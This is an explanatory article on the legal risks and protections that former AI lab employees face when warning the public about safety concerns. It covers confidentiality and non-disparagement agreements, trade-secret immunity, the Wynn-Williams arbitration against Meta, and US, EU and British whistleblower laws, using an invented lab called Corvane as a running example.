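Securities law protects a narrower kind of speech. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to it. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement threatening discipline if they discussed the matter without permission, although the SEC knew of no one KBR had actually silenced. The rule covers communication with the SEC, so someone who posts the same information on X cannot rely on it.

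Most of these limits apply only when the speaker reports something illegal, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. For example, the law generally allows a lab to train a model it does not know how to control. Britain has a similar gap. In *Emily Maitlis's diary*, the broadcaster Emily Maitlis (2026) welcomes a British ban, starting in January, on agreements that cover up harassment or discrimination. She then asks what happens to technology staff who believe they have seen an existential risk.

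### The trade secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act does contain an exemption for whistleblowers, in section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code. Under the official text on GovInfo, the government's document site, a person is immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law for two kinds of disclosure:

- The person tells a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or a lawyer. They must do so in confidence and "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".
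- The person includes the secret in a document filed in a lawsuit or other proceeding, and files it under seal, which keeps it from the public.

Someone who sues an employer for retaliating over such a report may also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case. They must file any document containing it under seal and must not otherwise reveal it without a court order.

The immunity does not cover a public post, however serious the danger, because the post is not made "in confidence". It does not cover a conversation with a reporter either, because the resulting story would reach the public, even if it arguably also reached officials "indirectly". Disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR, the group at the centre of OpenAI's October dismissals, are not covered because evaluators are not government officials. Disclosures to a British regulator are not covered because its officials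 are not "federal, state or local".

The immunity applies only to trade secret claims, not contract claims, though a judge might refuse to enforce a contract against someone who had reported a crime to the police. PolicyRisk notes that the immunity covers contractors and consultants but doesn't excuse breaking into systems to get material. Employers must mention the immunity in any contract about confidential information. An employer that doesn't can still sue, but can't collect the extra penalty or its legal fees from that employee.

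Courts have disagreed about how early the immunity can end a case. Steven Grimes, a lawyer at Winston & Strawn, describes a company that accused a dismissed manager of keeping its trade secrets and passing some of them to her lawyer. She had given them to her lawyer under a court order, and the court found that this disclosure qualified for immunity. But in *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), the court refused to dismiss the claim at the start against an insurance employee who had taken boxes of documents to his lawyer, because it did not yet know what he planned to do with them. Even a person whom the immunity covers may therefore have to pay for part of a lawsuit before the case is dismissed.

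### Three sentences in a public post

Suppose a former Corvane researcher in California signed a confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement clause, and is considering posting three true sentences.

- **Safety culture:** "Corvane's leaders treat safety as a box to tick."
- **Computing power:** "Corvane promised its safety team a fifth of its computing power and never delivered it."
- **Unreleased model:** "Corvane's next model reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, which halves the cost of running it."

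Corvane made the promise about computing power publicly, but only its staff know that it fell short.

| Corvane's claim | Safety culture | Computing power | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of confidentiality | Weak, since the sentence reveals no information | Strong | Very strong |
| Breach of non-disparagement clause | Strong | Strong | Unclear, since a reader might take it as praise |
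| Trade secret misappropriation | None | Weak, since a rival learns little of use | Strong |
| Defamation | Weak, since nobody could prove it false | Fails because it is true | Fails because it is true |

The sentence about safety culture exposes the researcher to a lawsuit only because they signed a non-disparagement clause. Without that clause, Corvane would have almost nothing to sue over.

The sentence about computing power would be much more useful to readers, but it probably breaks both contracts. The researcher could wait until someone else reports the shortfall and then comment on that report, as former OpenAI staff could after Fortune reported that the company had not delivered its promised 20%. This is safer, but confirming a report from inside knowledge can also reveal confidential information.

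The sentence about the model reveals both a safety problem and a commercial secret. People may be unable to read the model's reasoning, but competitors would care more about the technique and the savings. If the researcher wrote only "People can't monitor how Corvane's next model reasons", the trade secret claim would be much weaker. The confidentiality claim would still be strong, because the researcher would be revealing something non-public about an unreleased product.

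### The same sentences told to a reporter

The researcher would break the same contracts by telling a reporter these things as by posting them online, even if the newspaper never printed them. A trade secret can be disclosed to just one unauthorised person, and a defamatory statement needs to reach only one person other than its subject.

In practice, though, Corvane would have to find out who talked and then prove it. A signed post identifies the person and provides the proof. With an anonymous source, Corvane may have only a list of suspects. In a civil case, it has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, and it could not do that against any one of four equally likely suspects.

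Corvane might try to make the newspaper name its source. Apple tried something similar after websites published its plans for an unreleased audio device in 2004. It sued the unknown leakers and sought their identities through one site's email provider. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court blocked the attempt, finding that the state's protections for journalists covered the people who ran the sites. No equivalent federal statute exists, so a reporter's protection in a federal case depends more on the judge.

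The newspaper's own checks would affect the three sentences differently.

| Sentence | Promises the source breaks by talking | What the newspaper might do | How easily Corvane could trace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | Non-disparagement clause | Cut it as unsupported opinion, or report that several staff agree | With difficulty, since anyone might have said it |
| Computing power | Both contracts | Look for internal figures and a second source, then ask Corvane to respond | Depends on how many people saw the figures |
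| Unreleased model | Confidentiality agreement, and the duty to protect trade secrets | Remove the technique and the savings on a lawyer's advice | Most easily, since few people would know |

The newspaper's lawyer represents the newspaper, not the source. The lawyer may reduce the harm to Corvane and make the source harder to identify by removing a technical detail, but the source has already broken the agreement. The newspaper is in a stronger legal position than its source. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the recording.

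A company that identifies a source can do that person a lot of harm without suing. Tyler Shultz, a former employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, was a confidential source for the *Wall Street Journal*'s 2015 reporting that its technology did not work as claimed. Theranos worked out that he had talked, and its lawyers accused him of revealing trade secrets. The company never took him to court, but he and his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. The *Journal*'s reporting was right, and Theranos later collapsed.

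If the newspaper itself reveals the source's name, the source may be able to sue it. Dan Cohen, the campaign worker whom two Minnesota papers named in 1982, sued them for breaking their promise not to name him. The papers argued that the First Amendment protected them because what they had printed was true. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co.* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled against them five to four, reasoning that the law on keeping promises applies to the press as it does to everyone else. Minnesota's highest court then upheld Cohen's damages award because he had relied on the promise and was harmed when the papers broke it.

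A former AI researcher whom a newspaper named after promising anonymity could have a harder time winning damages than Cohen, who had handed over public court records. The newspaper might argue that the researcher's losses came from the researcher's own breach of a confidentiality agreement with the employer. Any damages would also arrive years after the employer learned the researcher's name.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

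Sarah Wynn-Williams was Facebook's director of global public policy until the company, now called Meta, fired her in 2017. In her memoir *Careless People*, published in March 2025, she accuses executives of cruelty and describes Mark Zuckerberg's alleged efforts to win favour with Chinese officials. Meta calls the book "divorced from reality".

Meta could silence her without proving that, because she had agreed not to disparage the company. It went to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court, and had an emergency order within two days of the book's publication. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, found Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss". According to The Washington Times (2025), the order forbids her to promote the book or to disparage Meta, even with comments she believes are true.

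Reports differ on when she made this promise. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, says she signed it when she joined. Other reports, including those on her own lawsuit, say it was part of her 2017 severance agreement, and this account seems more reliable. According to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, Meta says she accepted a $780,000 payout with that agreement.

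The order did not stop *Careless People*, which became a bestseller. Its publisher, Macmillan, said it was not a party to the author's contract and would "absolutely continue to support and promote" the book, as Fortune (2025) reported. Macmillan also said that the order did not refer to the book's claims, so readers cannot treat the order as a finding that those claims are false.

Someone who posts directly is both author and publisher. If an arbitrator made a similar order against a former AI researcher with a blog, there would be no separate publisher, like Macmillan, free to keep distributing the warning. Other people could still quote what they had already seen, but the researcher might have to delete the post and could not answer questions about it. A newspaper that had already interviewed the researcher would be in much the same position as Macmillan.

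Wynn-Williams sued Meta in federal court in California on 25 June 2026 to cancel the order and her severance agreement. She says she signed the agreement under duress because she needed health insurance for herself and her two children. She alleges that Meta is seeking $50,000 for each violation (Ortutay, 2026, *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*). At that rate, sixteen violations would cost her more than her whole payout, and a seven-part thread would cost her $350,000 if each post counted separately. According to PPC Land, Meta also wants the proceeds of the book.

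The lawsuit also alleges that Meta sent people to photograph her at public events, and that when she sat silently on a panel, Meta objected because the other speakers were critics of the company. Meta says she is using the courts to sell books.

A judge heard arguments on 20 August 2026, and Wynn-Williams was still under the order in early December. Soon after the book came out, experts told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that federal and state laws protected the book and its author. They may turn out to be right, but the order has barred her from promoting it for more than 20 months.

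On 26 November she gave the Orwell Lecture in London but could not discuss her own experiences at Facebook. Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* quotes her as saying of such disputes, "It is one person against a building full of lawyers." The order has also brought her attention. Maitlis says more than 13 million people have watched a clip of her having to leave a studio so that others can discuss her book.

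A departing AI researcher who signs no exit agreement would be in a better position than Wynn-Williams, because Meta's case against her depends on a clause she accepted along with a payment. Her case is more relevant to researchers who do sign one.

### Have AI labs sued their critics?

AI labs do sue when they think a competitor has gained from their secrets. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. But Leike, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Coxon do not appear to have been sued over their public statements. OpenAI also does not appear to have sued the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026, although it accused them of mishandling sensitive information.

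A lab has good reasons not to sue. If the case reached court, the lab would have to hand over internal records, and its staff might have to explain under oath how they tested its models. The lawsuit would also draw more attention to the warning. Until 2024, OpenAI could also put pressure on former staff through their equity, which was faster and less public than suing them.

There could still be disputes that outsiders don't know about, because arbitration is usually private and a lawyer's letter may be enough to stop a post before it appears. A company can also use a lawsuit against someone else to demand a critic's messages. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, said that OpenAI had used its legal fight with Elon Musk to demand Calvin's private messages, including those with former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was backing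 its critics.

Companies in other industries have sued. Brown & Williamson sued Jeffrey Wigand in November 1995, accusing him of breaking his confidentiality agreement by talking about its cigarettes. It dropped the case in 1997 as part of the tobacco industry's proposed settlement with state governments, which had found his evidence useful. A former AI researcher could not count on similar support from state governments.

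## Do whistleblower laws protect a warning made to the public?

Whistleblower laws in the United States mostly don't protect warnings made to the public. They usually protect a report only if it goes to certain recipients, such as a regulator, a member of Congress or a manager. They don't cover a thread on X or a tip to a reporter, however serious the danger. The European Union and Britain protect some public statements, but a typical resignation thread is unlikely to meet their conditions.

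A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* sorts the possible recipients into three levels: the employer, a government body, and the public, including the press. US laws for private-sector staff generally protect reports to the first two but not to the public.

Suppose an engineer at Corvane, the invented lab, learns that the company gave outside testers four days with a new model after promising thirty in its published safety rules. State law probably forbids Corvane from punishing the engineer for telling California's attorney general. But if the engineer posts the same information on X or gives it to a newspaper, Corvane can fire them for it without breaking the state's whistleblower laws. The First Amendment doesn't protect the engineer either, because it restricts the government,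 not private employers.

These laws also offer less to people who have already left. The usual remedies are reinstatement and back pay. Someone who resigned in protest may want neither and is more likely to need protection from lawsuits, blacklisting and loss of equity.

### Who can report what, and to whom

| US law | Who it covers | Former staff | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
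| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Not mentioned | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the state's frontier AI rules | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | A new employer cannot punish a report made in an old job | Violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
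| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees and individual contractors | Covered | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Employers cannot interfere with their next job | Much the same as New York | Government agencies, courts, company superiors |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Staff of public companies and their contractors | Labor Department rules include them | Fraud against shareholders and breaches of securities rules | Federal agencies, Congress, managers |
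| Dodd-Frank Act | Anyone who reports to the SEC | Can report and claim a reward | Possible securities violations | The SEC |

None of the six lists a reporter or the public as a recipient.

**California** has the most specific law for AI staff. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law also bars contracts that prevent such a report, according to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

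SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the think tank LawAI, notes that nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read the definition. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team, would probably have qualified. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining and might not have, so he could have been unprotected even if he had reported confidentially to the attorney general about extinction.

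Labor Code 1102.5 covers every employee, but only for reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 made it more useful by turning some broken safety promises into violations. Large developers must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and avoid materially false statements about it. The Corvane engineer could report the four days of testing as a breach of the law if the promise was in the framework. But section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against staff who reveal trade secrets. LawAI also points out that contractors generally get no protection from either California law.

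An employee might report to the attorney general and post the same warning publicly. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, SB 53 requires the company to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The public post could be such a reason, especially if it broke a confidentiality rule.

New York's new AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has no section protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March 2026 removed that section. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates the removal to an earlier draft, but both report that the final version lacks it.

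New York's general whistleblower law, Section 740, is broader than California's. It protects former employees and does not require an illegal act or a threat to more than 50 people. A departing researcher in New York who reasonably believed that a model was dangerous could report it to a public body such as a regulator, a legislature or the police.

**Illinois** enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The law defines a covered employee almost exactly as California does. It also exempts these employees' reports from public-records requests, so a reporter could not obtain one from the state through such a request. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the law also extends the state's general Whistleblower Act to good-faith reports of violations of the new rules.

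SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, but developers do not have to publish a safety framework under it until 2028, so there will be fewer broken commitments to report in the first year. The state must also set up a way for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident, which a former employee could use whether or not they qualified as a covered employee.

### The Boeing auditors who talked to a newspaper

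The clearest ruling on leaks to the press came in a case under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann audited the computer controls behind Boeing's financial reporting. They thought the controls were poor and that managers were pressing auditors to approve them. After raising concerns inside the company, both spoke to a reporter at the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*, which published an article in 2007. Boeing fired them for giving information to the media without permission.

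In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled for Boeing. Section 806 of the Act protects people who provide information to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor, or who "cause information to be provided" to them. The auditors argued that talking to a newspaper met the second condition, because a story could alert Congress or investigators. The judges disagreed because that reading would protect almost any disclosure, and Congress would have had no need to list recipients.

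The ruling binds federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Under it, Boeing could lawfully fire Tides and Neumann for repeating their complaint to a journalist, even though they had first complained to their managers, which the law protected.

### What changed when Anthropic went public

The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. This brought the company's staff under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta already worked for listed companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says the Act may protect employees of public AI companies who report shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules.

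That requirement excludes many safety concerns. But if Anthropic told investors that its models were well contained while its own tests showed otherwise, an employee could report a possible fraud to the SEC, to Congress or to a manager. Anthropic could not lawfully punish the employee for the report, or use an earlier agreement to force the dispute into private arbitration.

The listing did not make it safer to talk to reporters. Five days later, Axios published its article about employees' fears over unreleased models. If Anthropic identified one of its employees as a source and fired them for the leak, a section 806 claim based on the conversation with Axios would fail under *Tides*.

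Anthropic's stock market listing probably reduced its power to pressure critics by shutting them out of share sales, as OpenAI once threatened to do. Staff can sell vested shares on the market, usually after a waiting period of several months.

The SEC's whistleblower programme covers private companies. Anyone, including a former employee, can send the agency a tip and may receive 10% to 30% of the money it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. A source who went to a newspaper first can still qualify for an award, but someone else who only forwards the article cannot. The Dodd-Frank Act, which created the programme, has stricter requirements for protection from retaliation. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court denied Paul Somers that protection because he had complained to senior managers but not to the SEC before his employer fired him.

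In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's employment and exit agreements broke the SEC's rule against impeding reports to the agency. That rule covers only contact with the SEC.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in Congress would fill many of these gaps without changing the position of a public post. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and contractors, and would forbid retaliation after they left as well as during their employment. They could report three things:

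- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology;
- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The last of these would cover some dangers that are legal. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, argues that new technology can create serious risks before legislators can ban them. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that the bill, unlike SB 53, would apply well beyond frontier developers.

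Warnings are protected only if they go to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the attorney general, members or committees of Congress, supervisors, or colleagues with the power to deal with the problem. A former employee would be protected for calling a senator's office, but not for calling the *New York Times*. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

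Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, includes its own version of these protections. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any still unfinished when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

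In their August article, Sayidali and colleagues proposed three changes. The first would ban gag clauses that discourage protected reports, even if the company never enforces them. They cite a March report by a congressional watchdog, which found that sweeping confidentiality agreements deter staff who do not realise the agreements are unenforceable. The second would protect outside testers and unpaid academics, who depend on access that a lab can revoke. The third would name clawing back equity as a form of retaliation. The first and third would have helped Daniel Kokotajlo, but neither would have made his forum comments a protected disclosure.

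All three writers had gone further a month earlier. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, proposed protecting a public disclosure in any of these circumstances:

1. The person had already reported the problem, internally or to an authority, and nobody took adequate action within a reasonable time.
2. The person reasonably believed that there was an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
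3. The person reasonably believed that reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

Classified information would stay unprotected. The August article does not mention this proposal, perhaps because the other three changes adapt tools that federal law already uses and so seemed to have a better chance.

Gitau and colleagues also object that the bill protects an employee who reports a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. The employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. They would instead protect reports of the danger itself. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* suggests also protecting reports that a company breached its own safety protocols, which would cover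 much of what former OpenAI staff have complained about.

### Where the law does protect public statements

Federal government employees in the United States have some legal protection when they disclose dangers to the public, but staff at private AI companies have no equivalent. Gitau and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call protection for direct public disclosure unprecedented in the country. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that his agency planned to remove marshals from overnight flights to save money. The agency cancelled the plan after the story appeared, and later fired him. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled in his favour because the law for federal staff protects "any disclosure" of certain dangers unless a statute or a secrecy order forbids it, and he had broken only an agency regulation.

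**The European Union's** 2019 Whistleblower Directive also covers private companies. It requires member states to protect people who reveal breaches of EU law in listed fields, including people who learned of the breach in a job they have since left. From August 2026 it also covers breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

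Article 15 of the directive covers statements to the public. A person who reasonably believes that the information is true can qualify in one of two ways. One is to report first to an authority, with or without telling the employer beforehand, and go public if no appropriate action follows in time. The authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases. The other is to go public immediately, with reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

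- The breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it risks irreversible damage.
- Reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone might destroy evidence or the authority was itself involved.

In **Britain**, the Employment Rights Act 1996 lets a worker disclose information that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. Appeal courts have extended the protection to former workers.

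A disclosure to the public or the press must meet further tests under section 43G. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. They must also have already told the employer or an official regulator, or have had good reason to expect that doing so would lead to punishment or, if no regulator is responsible, to the concealment of evidence. Section 43H removes this last requirement if the problem is "exceptionally serious". Any part of a contract that forbids a protected disclosure is void.

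### Would a resignation thread qualify?

Suppose a researcher leaves one of Corvane's European offices and posts a thread. In it, the researcher claims that Corvane's leaders treat safety as a formality, that AI could kill everyone within ten years, and that testers got four days with the last model instead of thirty. The researcher had complained to a manager but had not contacted any authority.

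| Condition | Where it applies | Does the thread meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| It reveals a breach of EU law | EU | Only the testing claim might, if the shortfall broke the AI Act |
| It conveys information rather than bare opinion | Britain | The testing claim does; the remark about leaders probably does not |
| The speaker reasonably believes it | Both | Yes |
| An authority had its chance to act, or an exception applies | EU | No, unless the danger was imminent or manifest, or reporting was risky or hopeless |
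| The speaker told the employer first | Britain, under section 43G | Yes |
| The speaker sought no personal gain | Britain | Yes, unless someone paid for the story |
| Going public was reasonable | Britain | Uncertain |

In Dublin, the thread would probably not qualify for protection. The researcher could improve their chances by reporting to an authority and waiting three months, but in that time Corvane might release the model and begin training the next. In London, the testing claim has a fair chance of protection because the researcher had raised it inside the company. The other two claims would be harder to protect. In *Kilraine v. Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal required enough specific facts to show the problem, and a general prediction about the industry contains little about Corvane.

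Most of the real warnings since 2024 would have a weaker claim to protection, because they contain little an outsider could check. Steven Adler's posts about the AI race did not identify a breach by OpenAI. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, which would make an EU claim difficult. Jan Leike had argued with OpenAI's leaders before he posted, which would meet the British condition about telling the employer, but his best-known sentence was an opinion about culture. Failing these tests does not make a post illegal, but it leaves the speaker subject to the same contract and defamation law as anyone else.

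### Should the law protect public warnings?

Supporters of protecting public warnings argue that a confidential report may achieve nothing, even if the official who receives it agrees, because officials often lack power over risks that break no law. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless a law has been violated, that the state office receiving companies' incident reports has no clear power to make them change course, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

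Public pressure can work where officials have no power. OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel vested equity within days of Vox's reporting, before any regulator had acted. Gitau and colleagues add that protected warnings could substitute for some regulation, because companies could move quickly as long as the public would hear about serious dangers.

In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that lawful conduct can still be a matter of public concern. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, had given a journalist documents about multinational companies' tax arrangements, which were legal. A Luxembourg court convicted him and fined him €1,000. The European Court found that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression.

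Opponents of protecting public warnings worry first about secrets. A memo explaining how a model escaped its test environment might also help an attacker or a competitor, and nobody can take it back once it is on X. An official can read the same memo in confidence, and US trade secret law already grants immunity for some reports of that kind. Supporters of the federal bill have generally described it as a way to protect reports to officials. In a statement from the Office of Senator Coons (2025), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode called the bill a safety valve for getting national security concerns to regulators.

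They also worry about false accusations. Whistleblower laws deliberately protect people who are reasonable but mistaken, because few would report anything if they had to be right. A mistaken claim does little harm when an investigator checks it privately, but one that goes straight to millions of people can damage a company and its staff before anyone has looked at the evidence.

The objection about secrets is convincing for technical documents but weak for a complaint like the one about testers, because a rival would learn almost nothing from it. Legislators could protect the complaint but exclude details that would help someone copy or attack a model. *A Right to Warn* accepts a similar limit, calling for freedom to speak publicly as long as trade secrets are protected.

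False accusations are harder to deal with, and the conditions that Gitau and colleagues propose might not filter out many. If no authority has power over a lawful risk, almost any AI researcher could reasonably believe that reporting it would be futile and go straight to the public. Requiring researchers to notify an authority first, and then wait days instead of months, would at least give someone a chance to look at the evidence. But it would delay warnings about models that a lab was about to release, unless the law made an exception for imminent danger.
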